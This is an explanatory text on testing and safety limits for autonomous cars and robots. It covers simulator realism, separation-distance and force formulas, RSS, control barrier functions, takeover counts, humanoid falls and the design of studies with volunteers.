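Some developers want simulation to replace much more than a quarter of physical trials. Raquel Urtasun, the founder of the automated-lorry company Waabi, argues that simulation can "dramatically reduce" the road driving needed for testing, provided developers prove that the simulator is realistic across a comprehensive range of situations. In *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025), she reports a score of 99.7% for the company's simulator, Waabi World, and calls this "irrefutable evidence" that it faithfully reproduces real driving.

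Waabi's method is sound in principle. The company recreates a real drive in the simulator, including the other vehicles, the weather and the road surface. It then runs the same version of its driving software there and compares the path of the simulated lorry with that of the real one. The score is

realism = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Urtasun makes a good case for comparing simulated and real drives in pairs, instead of checking only that events such as hard braking are equally common in both. A simulated lorry might brake because it falsely detects pedestrians in a crowd, while the real one brakes for scraps of tyre on a motorway. The hard-braking totals could match even though the simulator gets both situations wrong.

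The score is hard to interpret. Urtasun doesn't specify what the distance is relative to. If it is the distance travelled, an average error of 0.3% over 500 m is 1.5 m. An error of that size in the direction of travel hardly matters on an empty road, but a sideways one could matter a great deal with a car in the next lane. The score can also be high despite a few serious errors. If 99 drives out of 100 match perfectly and the other has an error of 30%, the score is still 99.7%.

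Waabi has shown realism only for the kinds of situation where it has paired data. The five examples in Urtasun's post are routine manoeuvres, such as changing lanes for a slow truck, taking an exit and letting other vehicles merge. They give little reason to trust the simulator when a tyre bursts or a car spins across the carriageway. Urtasun points out that recreating dangerous situations for testing is ethically problematic and often impossible, but Waabi can't check how realistic its simulations of them are without some physical version to compare them with.

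Adding more ordinary paired drives wouldn't solve this. If 300 randomly chosen drives all matched, a developer could be 95% confident that the simulator goes badly wrong in fewer than 1% of such drives. Crashes that happen on one merge in a million could all fall within that 1%. Waabi may well be able to replace much routine motorway driving with simulation, and regulators accept virtual tests if a developer shows that they are credible. But Waabi can't use its score to support a claim about how often the lorry will crash.

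## Setting safety limits that do not depend on the learned objective

Because simulation can miss rare failures, developers usually add a *safety layer* before people stand near the robot. This separate component limits or overrides the robot's actions regardless of the learned objective. A simple safety layer slows a robot arm when someone comes close, even if the objective rewards speed.

Testing a robot with a safety layer measures the combined performance of the learned policy and the layer. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports 18 physical runs in which a robot with both succeeded 61.1% of the time and never hit anything. With the layer switched off, the success rate was the same, but the collision rate was 27.8%. A tester who saw only the first result could easily conclude that the policy avoided collisions on its own.

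### Counting the interventions

Testers can detect this masking by logging every intervention, including the action the policy proposed and the action the robot took. Suppose two cars each attempt 200 merges with a layer that blocks any merge into too small a gap. Neither car crashes, but the layer blocks 60 merges by the car with the hurried weights and two by the car with the cautious weights. If the layer fails one time in 1,000 when it is needed, the hurried car will make an unprotected bad merge about three times in 10,000 attempts, and the cautious car about once in 100,000.

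This calculation assumes that the layer fails independently of the policy. If they share a camera that misses a van, both can fail at once, so a layer with its own sensors gives better protection. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* describes one failure in which a tracking system gave the robot the wrong position and threw off its navigation. The robot still avoided obstacles because its layer didn't depend on that tracker.

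In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) ran a driving policy through 1,708 simulated scenarios, and it crashed or left the drivable area in 244 of them. They then added a learned correction that switches on when it predicts trouble. It switched on in 202 of the 244 unsafe scenarios, but in only 85 of the 1,464 safe ones. A log of these interventions would have shown a developer most of the unsafe scenarios, but not the 42 in which the correction never switched on.

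The measured rate of correction also depends on whether it is counted by scenario or by time. In the safe scenarios, the correction switched on in 5.8% of scenarios but was active for only 1.2% of the time. An overly sensitive safety layer will often interrupt even a good policy, so the log should also record the size of each correction.

### Keeping a robot arm at a distance

The main international safety standard for industrial arms is ISO 10218. Its 2011 edition gave few details about robots that share a workspace with people, and a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, supplied more in 2016. According to ISO (2025), the new edition of the standard's second part includes that content. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the documents in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found that the formulas for separation distance are now in a binding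 annex.

The formulas are part of a method called *speed and separation monitoring*, which keeps the robot far enough from people that it can stop before anyone reaches it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical installation, in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field and stops if they enter the protective field.

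*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms of the required distance:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r is the robot's speed towards the person, T_r is the system's reaction time and T_s is the robot's stopping time. S_s is the distance the robot covers while braking. C is the distance a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor detects it, and the two Z terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

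If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, it has to assume 1.6 m/s (*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*, 2021). If the robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and takes another 0.3 s to stop, the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m in that time. The robot covers 0.10 m before it reacts and, if it brakes evenly, 0.15 m while stopping. Adding 0.15 m for the three allowances brings the required distance to 1.04 m.

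Most of that distance comes from the person's movement, so a robot that can stop sooner can work much closer to people. At 0.25 m/s, with the same braking, the arm stops in 0.075 s and the required distance falls to about 0.46 m, so the robot can keep working slowly while someone stands within a metre of it.

The calculated distance is only as accurate as its inputs. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes a maximum human speed of 0.8 m/s because its workspace was small. That speed would cut the 1.04 m to 0.72 m. Before allowances for sensing the person, *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates 0.236 m for an arm that moves at 5 m/s and stops in 0.1 s over 5 cm. But an arm that brakes at a constant rate from that speed in 0.1 s travels 25 cm, which would raise the distance to about 0.44 m. Integrators should measure the stopping distance with the arm's real tool and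 load.

### Limiting the force of contact

A robot arm can't stay a metre away from someone while handing them a cup. The standard's other main method, *power and force limiting*, permits contact but limits its force and pressure. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the standard distinguishes contact that traps a body part from an impact from which it can recoil. The standard lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. This list is not formally binding, but the binding text refers to it and requires integrators to measure the forces and pressures.

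An integrator can convert a force limit into a speed limit, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes. The method treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k, which absorbs F²/(2k) of energy when the force reaches F. If the force limit is 100 N and k is 10,000 N/m, the energy limit is 0.5 J. If the moving part of the arm has an effective mass of 6 kg and the person's forearm 2 kg, their combined effective mass in the impact is 1 / (1/6 + 1/2) = 1.5 kg. The robot can then move at up to √(2 × 0.5 / 1.5), or about 0.8 m/s.

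This calculation doesn't cover the danger from the object in the gripper. ISO's introduction contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. A robot carrying a cup of boiling tea can scald someone even when it moves slowly enough to stay well within the force limit.

The standard also covers only industrial workplaces where the people allowed near the robot are working adults. ISO excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach. The developer of a household robot arm can use the formulas, but would need other evidence that the limits suit a child or a frail person.

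### A following distance for cars

A car on a motorway can't stop whenever another vehicle comes within a fixed distance. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS, instead calculates how much room a car needs at its current speed. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems. For a car at speed v_r behind another at speed v_f, the minimum safe distance is

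d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. The response time is ρ, and a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate before it responds. After that, it brakes at b_r or harder, while the car ahead brakes at no more than b_f.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, and the rear car might accelerate at 2 m/s² before braking at 4 m/s². The car ahead can brake at 8 m/s². The distance is then

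10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m

When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must make a *proper response*. It may accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² during the response time, and must then brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before the gap is safe, it must stay stopped until it is. A car following this rule starts to respond while it still has room to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that it never hits the car ahead, provided the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed.

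They extend the model to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians through five common-sense rules:

- Don't hit someone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Give right of way rather than take it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The aim is for the car never to *cause* a collision. No rule can prevent every collision, since a car surrounded by traffic may have no escape if another driver steers into it.

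The parameters control how cautious the car is. If the designer assumes that the rear car will brake at 6 m/s², the required gap falls from 40 m to 22 m. If the designer instead assumes that the car ahead could stop instantly, the gap rises to 65 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that extreme caution would disrupt normal traffic flow, and argue that regulators should set the values.

Even moderate values can make merging slow. With the same parameters, a lorry at 28 m/s must stay about 70 m behind a car at the same speed. The driver in the earlier example, who joined the motorway 10 m ahead of a lorry, would have broken this rule. A car that obeyed it might wait a long time to merge at rush hour.

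Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes RSS as a way to break safety into checkable conditions, rather than a way to drive. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the RSS distance rules for cars travelling in the same and opposite directions. It treats the two cases separately because it assumes that a car stops fully before it changes direction.

### Control barrier functions

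A *control barrier function* can enforce many kinds of limit while changing the policy's actions as little as possible. The designer defines a quantity h that is zero or positive whenever the robot is safe, such as the distance to the nearest person minus half a metre. The filter then requires

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the policy's action meets this condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise, the filter selects the closest action that does.

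Suppose γ is 2 per second and the policy commands an arm to move at 1 m/s towards someone standing still. At a distance of 1.5 m, h is 1 and may fall at up to 2 m/s, so the filter does nothing. At 0.8 m, h is 0.3 and may fall at only 0.6 m/s, so the filter slows the arm to that speed. A larger γ would let the arm approach faster before the filter intervened.

If the person walks towards the arm, the filter may have to reverse it. At 0.6 m, h may fall at no more than 0.2 m/s, but a person approaching at 0.5 m/s makes it fall faster, so the arm has to back away at 0.3 m/s. There is a proof that h never drops below zero as long as the arm can always retreat fast enough. The proof no longer applies if the person lunges and the arm can't keep up.

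The simple h above ignores the time a real arm needs to brake. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) defines h as the smallest distance predicted between person and robot during an emergency stop, minus a 25 cm margin. The prediction uses the person's measured speed and acceleration, and assumes the acceleration stays constant during the stop. The paper compares a conventional speed limiter, based on an assumed approach speed, with two controllers that use this h. Each controller ran for 15,000 simulated seconds against the same recorded human movements.

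| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional speed limiter | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier function, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.9% |
| Barrier function, kept near the path | 789 | 92.9% |

The conventional limiter stopped the arm so often that it completed only about a twentieth as many laps as the third controller. The second controller was the fastest, but it dodged so widely that the arm entered the operator's workspace. The third slows the arm along its path and allows only limited detours, which seems by far the best compromise. But the recorded people couldn't react to the robot, and a real operator might move differently beside an arm that swerves.

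In a physical test of the third controller, h fell below zero when a person moved quickly towards the robot. The arm kept moving towards them for short periods because it couldn't reverse at once. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger margin, which would presumably reduce the number of extra laps. Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" is too strong, since the guarantee holds only while the arm has a safe action available.

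Their software also failed to find an answer in time in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. When this happens, the controller repeats its previous command for 2 ms, which is probably harmless unless several failures occur in a row.

### What the proofs assume

All three limits on distance depend on assumptions that a tester has to check separately.

| Limit | Sensing | The machine | Other people |
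|---|---|---|---|
| Separation distance | Locates the person to within the allowances | Stops in the stated time and distance | Approach at 1.6 m/s or less |
| RSS following distance | Measures the gap and both speeds | Responds in 0.5 s and brakes at 4 m/s² or harder | Driver ahead brakes at 8 m/s² or less and doesn't reverse |
| Control barrier function | Measures h and how fast it is changing | Always has an action that meets the condition | Move as the model predicts |

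None of the proof's assumptions concern the learned objective, so the developer doesn't have to repeat the proof after retraining the policy. But the assumptions can still be wrong in ordinary conditions. Rain can halve a car's braking force, and a worker who trips can move toward a robot arm faster than the assumed 1.6 m/s.

### Layers around learned policies

Several groups have recently added safety layers to policies that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) sets out three measures for testing these layers: how often the robot completes the task, how often it hits an obstacle, and how often it completes the task without hitting one. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) shows why all three are needed.

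| Measure | Policy alone | With safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Collision | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Task completed without a collision | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The layer made no clear difference to how often the policy completed its tasks, but it made collisions less common. Over half of the policy's successes without the layer involved a collision, compared with about 18% with it. Although this is a large improvement, the arm still collided in 27% of runs with the layer, so it is far from ready to work beside people.

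In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) use a safety layer to protect the whole arm and any object it holds from collisions. In simulated tasks with added obstacles, the layer raised the rate of collision avoidance from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot also completed more tasks. They also ran it on a physical arm with moving obstacles and people interfering.

A safety layer for grasping has to distinguish the target from the obstacles, or it will stop the arm from touching the target. *Your Model Already Knows* uses the policy's internal attention to identify the object it is reaching for, then removes that object from the list of obstacles. But this makes the layer depend on the policy it is supposed to check. If the policy reaches for the wrong object, the layer may stop protecting that object.

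Guan and Li's correction for cars made 117 of the 244 unsafe scenarios safe and 13 of the 1,464 safe ones unsafe, reducing the total number of unsafe scenarios from 244 to 140. Retraining the whole policy to be safer fixed a similar share of the unsafe scenarios but made 593 of the previously safe ones unsafe. This strongly supports correcting the policy only where necessary. Their theoretical guarantee assumes exact knowledge of when the car can recover, but the working system estimates this with neural networks.

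### Whether the limits make a bad objective tolerable

Supporters of safety layers argue that firm limits make errors in the objective tolerable. If the merging car wrongly learned the hurried weights, the layer would stop it from taking a dangerous gap, and the passenger would only have an unpleasant ride. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that testing alone can't provide the same assurance. They estimate that showing a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would require starting again.

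Critics answer that many harms don't involve getting too close to something. A car can keep a safe distance from everything while it passes a stopped school bus or blocks an ambulance. Designers can add rules for such cases, and RSS already has rules on right of way and visibility. But someone has to think of each rule in advance, which is what learning the objective was meant to avoid.

Rules that aren't about distance can also be hard to enforce. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested layers that take limits in ordinary language, including limits on the order in which a robot does things. On one ordering task that used camera images, the layer trained on all the limits had an intervention rate of 69%. The robot kept to the right order in 64% of runs but never completed the task. A version trained only on that limit had a success rate of 2%.

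The critics also object that stopping, the usual last resort, can be dangerous. A layer that stops too readily brings back the freezing robot problem, and a stationary car on a fast road is a hazard to the traffic behind it. The problem is worse for two-legged robots. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that the usual emergency stop, cutting the power, brings an ordinary arm to a harmless standstill but makes a walking humanoid fall over.

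Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a small work cell for a humanoid robot with a light curtain, an emergency stop and a safety controller. Established methods can certify this equipment up to the point where it sends the stop command. The robot then has to keep its balance while it halts, using software and an onboard computer that have no safety certification. The safety layer therefore depends on the robot's own control policy to bring it to a safe stop.

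Sometimes the safest action is to speed up, which a safety layer that can only brake cannot do. In one of Guan and Li's simulated scenarios, a car slowed for a red light while another vehicle waited at the side to let it pass. The car kept slowing, the other vehicle pulled out, and they collided. With the correction on, the car accelerated briefly three times and passed the other vehicle with about half a metre to spare. Removing either of the first two bursts caused a crash. The example doesn't show that a real car should do the same, because the other vehicle was following a recording and couldn't brake, and speeding up towards a red light may create a different danger.

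## Physical tests on tracks, in laboratories and with volunteers

In the red-light scene, a real driver might have braked or pulled out anyway. Developers have to put real people near the real machine to find out. These are the first tests in which a mistake can injure someone, so developers bring people in gradually.

### Who goes near the robot first

Testers usually run the robot alone first, then around dummies or soft targets, then trained staff, then volunteers, and finally the public, with a supervisor who can take control.

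| Who is near the robot | What the test can show that simulation can't | Typical condition for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Actual stopping distance, delays and sensor noise | The robot stops within the stated distance every time, even after losing a signal |
| Dummies and soft targets | Whether the real sensors detect a person-sized object, and how hard any contact is | No contact exceeds the limit, and the team can explain every missed detection |
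| Trained staff | How the robot and a real person respond to each other | Staff rarely have to stop the robot, and the team knows why each time |
| Volunteers | What untrained people do, and how safe they feel | No injuries, and no near misses that the team can't explain |
| The public, with a supervisor | Situations that nobody thought to stage | The team has enough evidence to remove the supervisor |

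Tests with a dummy can show that a robot's camera misses people in dark coats, but a dummy doesn't flinch or reach back for a cup. Staff do, but they have watched the robot for months and know when to keep their hands away. Volunteers are the first people tested who don't know this.

Changing a robot's learned objective means repeating some, but not all, of its earlier tests. Retraining an arm doesn't affect its brakes, but it may change how the arm approaches a hand, so the team should repeat the dummy tests before testing with volunteers again.

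Long experience at one step is weak evidence about the next. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation with its Digit robots. The models before the new Digit 5 had to work behind physical barriers. Those hours are good evidence that Digit can stack plastic bins but show very little about how it behaves beside a person.

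### Staged conflicts on a closed course

On a closed course, testers can stage a conflict that ordinary driving might not produce for years. A foam car on a low motorised platform cuts in ahead of the automated car, or a jointed dummy steps out from behind a parked van. A computer releases the target when the car reaches a set point, and if the car doesn't brake, the foam absorbs the impact.

Small timing errors matter in these tests. In the earlier example, an obstacle appeared 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, and an attentive driver stopped with about 2.4 m to spare. A target that the computer releases 0.1 s late appears only 28.5 m ahead, which cuts the margin to 0.9 m. Testers should therefore measure the distance in each run and use it in the human model instead of the planned distance.

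Waymo's collision-avoidance testing compares the car with NIEON, a model of an attentive driver. Waymo runs the scored tests in simulation, and builds some of the simulations from sensor data recorded on a test track. Engineers can then test each new version of the software in the same staged situation without going back to the track. But once the new version moves differently from the car that made the recording, the simulator has to generate the missing sensor data.

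Waymo's method covers conflicts that other road users start, so it misses the main danger from a car with the hurried weights, which is that it cuts in front of a lorry and leaves the lorry driver to avoid a collision. To test this, a trained driver can take the lorry driver's place at a modest speed while instruments record how hard they have to brake. The testers can then ask several people to make the same merge by hand and compare the results. They should also record how often the automated car abandons the merge and waits.

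Some track tests surround a real car with virtual vehicles, as Feng and colleagues did. Collisions with virtual vehicles can't hurt anyone, and the test still uses the car's real brakes and steering. But the car receives the virtual vehicles' positions from a computer, so the test can't show whether its sensors would detect a real lorry.

### Why counts of driver interventions mislead

After track testing, the car drives on public roads with a safety driver, who takes over if something looks wrong. The number of takeovers per thousand miles is a poor measure of safety, although it is easy to count and chart.

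| Car | Takeovers | Takeovers that prevented a collision |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 1 |
| Second | 8 | 4 |

Without a safety driver, the second car would have had four times as many collisions as the first, even though it is five times better by the usual count of driver takeovers. The first car's driver may be more cautious, or may have been told to take over near every school. A company could improve its count within a week by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, but this would make the tests more dangerous.

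The last column is much more useful but much harder to fill in, because someone has to work out what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. Waymo uses simulation for this, so the answer depends on how the simulated people behave. If they always brake in time, nearly every takeover looks unnecessary.

The count also leaves out takeovers that should have happened. Avride's crashes, for example, all happened with a trained operator on board. The count misses overcaution too, because a safety driver has little reason to take over while the car sits on a slip road for 40 seconds.

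The number of takeovers also depends on where and when a car drives. A car on empty suburban streets at noon will have fewer takeovers than one in a city centre, whatever their objectives. Developers can partly correct for this by comparing takeovers on the same routes at the same times of day, with drivers who have the same instructions. Even then, they learn more from investigating each takeover than from counting them.

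### Robots that learn from takeovers

The number of takeovers is a particularly poor measure for a robot that learned from them. The policy was trained to avoid whatever made its supervisor intervene, so a low count with the same supervisor mainly shows that the training worked. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained physical robots this way and tested them on separate tasks.

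In one experiment, a four-wheeled delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor 20 m long and 2.5 m wide, using only colour and depth images. A person watched with a joystick and took over when necessary. The method gave a high value to the person's actions and a low value to the robot actions they interrupted. It then spread those values to earlier moments, so that the robot learned to avoid situations that lead to a takeover. Training took about seven minutes of supervision, or 15 minutes including hardware delays.

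The researchers compared the robot with one that learned only by imitating a similar amount of human driving. Each robot attempted each task 20 times.

| Task | Imitation alone | Learning from takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 25% | 100% |
| Pass fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Pass a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stop for a person who appears suddenly | 60% | 100% |

In the last task, a person steps out from beyond the robot's view and leaves after two seconds. The robot passes only if it stops at once and then starts moving again. This is a good design because a robot that froze would fail. The robot trained by imitation sometimes made unnecessary emergency stops, and it got stuck in unfamiliar positions, such as facing a wall.

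The result for the walking person is harder to interpret. The robot fails if it hits anything or gets stuck, and the results don't separate the two, so the two failures in 20 could be two collisions with a pedestrian, two harmless halts or one of each.

Peng and colleagues also had robots follow a person at about 4 m, and counted a run as a failure if the robot came within 1 m, fell more than 5 m behind or lost track of the person. A four-legged robot trained by imitation alone failed every time the person turned sharply, which nobody had demonstrated in training. It succeeded in all 20 attempts when trained on takeovers, in which the supervisor had shown it how to recover when it was about to lose the person.

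These results are impressive for 15 minutes of training, but the tests were small and the people in them played set parts. A robot that fails to stop one time in ten would pass all 20 emergency-stop trials about 12% of the time.

### Measuring how hard an arm hits

Tests of robot arms with dummies include measuring contact force. The tester uses an instrument with a force sensor, a spring as stiff as the body part it represents and a soft pad in place of skin. The tester fixes the instrument where a hand or shoulder might be, drives the arm into it at working speed and records the force over time. A pressure-sensitive film shows whether the force was spread over a broad area or concentrated at a sharp edge.

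The recording usually has a brief peak from the impact. If the instrument is against a table, a steadier force may follow as the arm keeps pushing. The tester compares the peak with the limit for an impact and the steady part with the limit for trapping. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, lists a technical report, RIA TR R15.806, that describes how to check these forces against the limits in ISO/TS 15066. ISO (2020) has published separate guidance on test methods for personal care robots, including the apparatus, procedures and pass criteria.

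Measurements can correct a calculated speed limit. In the earlier example, a 100 N force limit allowed the arm to move at about 0.8 m/s. Suppose the instrument records 130 N at that speed because the gripper and its cables are heavier than the calculation assumed. Force is proportional to speed in the spring model, so the speed limit should fall to 0.8 × 100/130, or about 0.6 m/s. The tester should then repeat the measurement.

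A learned policy makes it harder to choose where to measure impacts. An arm that repeats one programmed path can hit someone at only a few places, but an arm running a learned policy may reach for a cup with its elbow out on one attempt and tucked in on the next, which changes its effective mass. Testers can log the arm's movements over a few thousand handovers and measure the fastest ones and those with the highest effective mass, but the next version of the policy may move the arm in other ways.

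### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A walking robot needs power to balance, so a Category 0 stop, which cuts its power, makes it fall. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, the Digit 5 weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall. If its centre of mass is halfway up, a fall releases about 129 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 1,140 J. Much of that energy would go into the floor and the robot's own joints, but even 1% of it would be over 20 times the 0.5 J that the earlier example allowed in an impact with a forearm.

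A balancing robot therefore has to keep its motors on until it reaches a posture that it can hold without them. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* describes how the Digit 5 moves aside or waits when it detects someone at a distance and can sit down if they come very close. Testers have to measure how long a robot takes to settle into such a posture. If it takes 1.5 s, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.4 m in that time, so the robot has to begin much earlier than an arm that stops in 0.3 s. The tests should include difficult cases, such as a robot halfway through a step on a ramp with a full load.

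If the battery connection fails or a knee motor breaks, the robot falls no matter what its safety controller commands, so the only way to protect people is to keep them out of its reach.

The existing safety standards don't fit these machines. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, the one for industrial arms omits the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots excludes factories. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill the gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including humanoids, four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels.

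The standard is still a committee draft. In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, says the project was approved in May 2025, with publication planned for about May 2028. In September 2026, TecnoAndroid reported that the committee was still reviewing the draft and that ISO's 89 voting members had yet to vote. Agility plans to give its first customers access to the Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, probably about a year before the standard is published.

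Even the finished document will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. A second part, on integrating these robots into a particular application, will follow. Neither part will cover humanoids in homes. China may move faster on mandatory rules. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that in December 2026 China's industry ministry invited comments on plans for compulsory standards for humanoids, including one on mechanical safety.

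Other standards measure how well a legged robot stays upright. According to Robotics 24/7, one subcommittee of the standards body ASTM chose to start by testing whether a robot falls when something disturbs it. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) describes a new international standard for service robots that covers walking on stairs, slopes and obstacles. Good results on these tests would mean fewer falls, but a fall would be just as dangerous to a person standing next to the robot.

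### Designing a study with volunteers

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new learned objective is better than the old one for a robot arm that hands people cups. Volunteers try the new version and rate it 5.8 out of 7 on average. The developer can learn almost nothing from this score, because people are often polite about robots, especially when the builder is present. The study needs a *comparison condition*, such as the old version tested under the same circumstances.

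Each volunteer can try both versions, so that differences between generous and harsh raters don't affect the comparison. But people get better at taking cups from a robot with practice, which gives the second version an advantage. The developer should choose each volunteer's order at random or have half the volunteers start with each version.

*Blinding* means hiding which version is running. Volunteers who know that one version is new may expect it to be better, and so may the researcher who judges whether a dropped cup was the robot's fault. Complete blinding is often impossible because volunteers can see differences between the versions, such as one being slower. The researcher can still withhold the labels from volunteers and have someone else score the videos without knowing which version they show.

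A study with volunteers should use both instruments and questionnaires, because how safe people feel can differ from how safe they are. When a robot hands an object to a volunteer, instruments can record the robot's smallest distance from the volunteer's face, the contact force and the time taken.

An ethics committee normally has to approve a study with volunteers before it starts. The committee checks that the risk is small and that the volunteers understand it and can leave at any time. Volunteers can't properly consent to a risk that the developer hasn't measured, which is another reason to finish the tests with dummies first.

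### Fifteen people and a Fetch arm

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) reports a physical test of DemPref, the method that combines demonstrations with preference queries. Fifteen people, six of whom had experience in robotics, each taught a Fetch arm to reach a goal while keeping low and avoiding a block.

Every participant used two training systems, and the researchers balanced the order across participants. One system learned from five demonstrations, which participants gave by steering the arm with a keyboard. The other, DemPref, learned from one demonstration and 15 preference queries. The researchers then used each learned reward to train a policy in simulation and ran each policy three times on the physical arm, in a different layout from the one used for teaching.

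Participants rated each robot from 1 to 7 on whether it accomplished the task and did what they wanted. They also rated how easy the system was to train and whether they would use it again. Finally, they said which robot did the task better and which system they would choose for a similar task. DemPref won both comparisons, with a p-value of 0.0201 for each. If each question was a simple choice between two systems, an approximate test gives that value for a vote of 12 to 3. An exact test gives 0.035 for the same vote, which is still fairly convincing for such a small study.

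Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use, although many had struggled with the keyboard. Each query took about 45 seconds to generate, and several people complained about the wait. One participant found the queries hard to understand.

In many cases the other robot didn't try to reach the goal. Learning from demonstrations had often put too much weight on avoiding collisions, and in one of the test layouts the block stood closer to the arm than it had during teaching. Going near the block then reduced the reward by more than reaching the goal added. A tester who counted only collisions would have given those runs a perfect score. Changing the layout was probably the best decision in the study, because it exposed this fault.

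The blinding was weaker. After watching each robot, participants rated how easy "this system" had been to train, so they must have known which system had produced the movements. Someone who had just struggled to give five demonstrations with a keyboard might have rated the result lower. The researchers could have shown all six runs in random order without labels, then asked about the training systems.

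The DemPref researchers also judged the result entirely by questionnaire. The learned reward used the gripper's distance from the goal, its height above the table and its distance from the block, all of which they could have measured on the physical arm. These measurements would have shown whether participants preferred DemPref because its robot got closer to the goal, stayed further from the block, or both.

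The comparison also put the demonstration-only system at a disadvantage. Palan and colleagues chose the number of demonstrations and queries so that a simulated user would teach both systems about equally well, but the simulated demonstrations came from an optimiser, while real people had to use a keyboard. Customers would have the same trouble giving demonstrations, so the comparison is still relevant to choosing a product.

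The study supports the claim that people get an arm closer to what they want with DemPref than with demonstrations alone. The obstacle was a stationary block and the participants only watched during the test, so the study provides no evidence about whether the arm would be safe or comfortable to work beside. It also didn't compare how long the two arms took.

### Blind trials without volunteers

Blinding also helps when no volunteers take part. In a typical test of a robot arm, an operator sets out the objects, starts the policy and decides whether it succeeded. An operator who hopes the new policy will do better may unknowingly place a mug at a slightly easier angle.

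In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Toyota Research Institute's robotics team compared robot-arm policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one, using blind trials in random order. The team ran about 1,800 trials on physical robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. Policies trained first on many tasks succeeded more often and learned new tasks from less data.

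The random order protects against unplanned changes in test conditions. If one policy runs on Monday and the other on Tuesday, a worn gripper pad or a cloudy sky can look like a difference between policies. Mixing the runs spreads these effects across both policies, and is as easy with 40 trials as with 1,800. The tasks didn't involve handing anything to a person, so the results measure competence but not behaviour around people.

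### How people change as they get used to a robot

Even a well-designed study with volunteers differs from daily life, because the volunteers know that someone is protecting them. Robinette and colleagues (2016) encountered this problem in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. A robot guided each participant to a room, then artificial smoke and alarms simulated a fire. All 26 participants followed the robot, although it had just guided half of them badly.

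The participants may have trusted the robot far too much. But they knew they were in an experiment, so they may have assumed that the researchers wouldn't let a robot lead them into danger. The study can't fully separate these explanations. Developers have the same problem when a volunteer calmly holds out a hand to a fast-moving robot arm, because the volunteer may be trusting the arm or the person with the emergency stop.

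Volunteers are also few and rarely typical. Most people in the driving-style study were under 25, and 11 of the 15 in the DemPref study were men. A delivery robot will meet toddlers, people with walking frames, and people who dislike robots, who seldom volunteer for robot studies.

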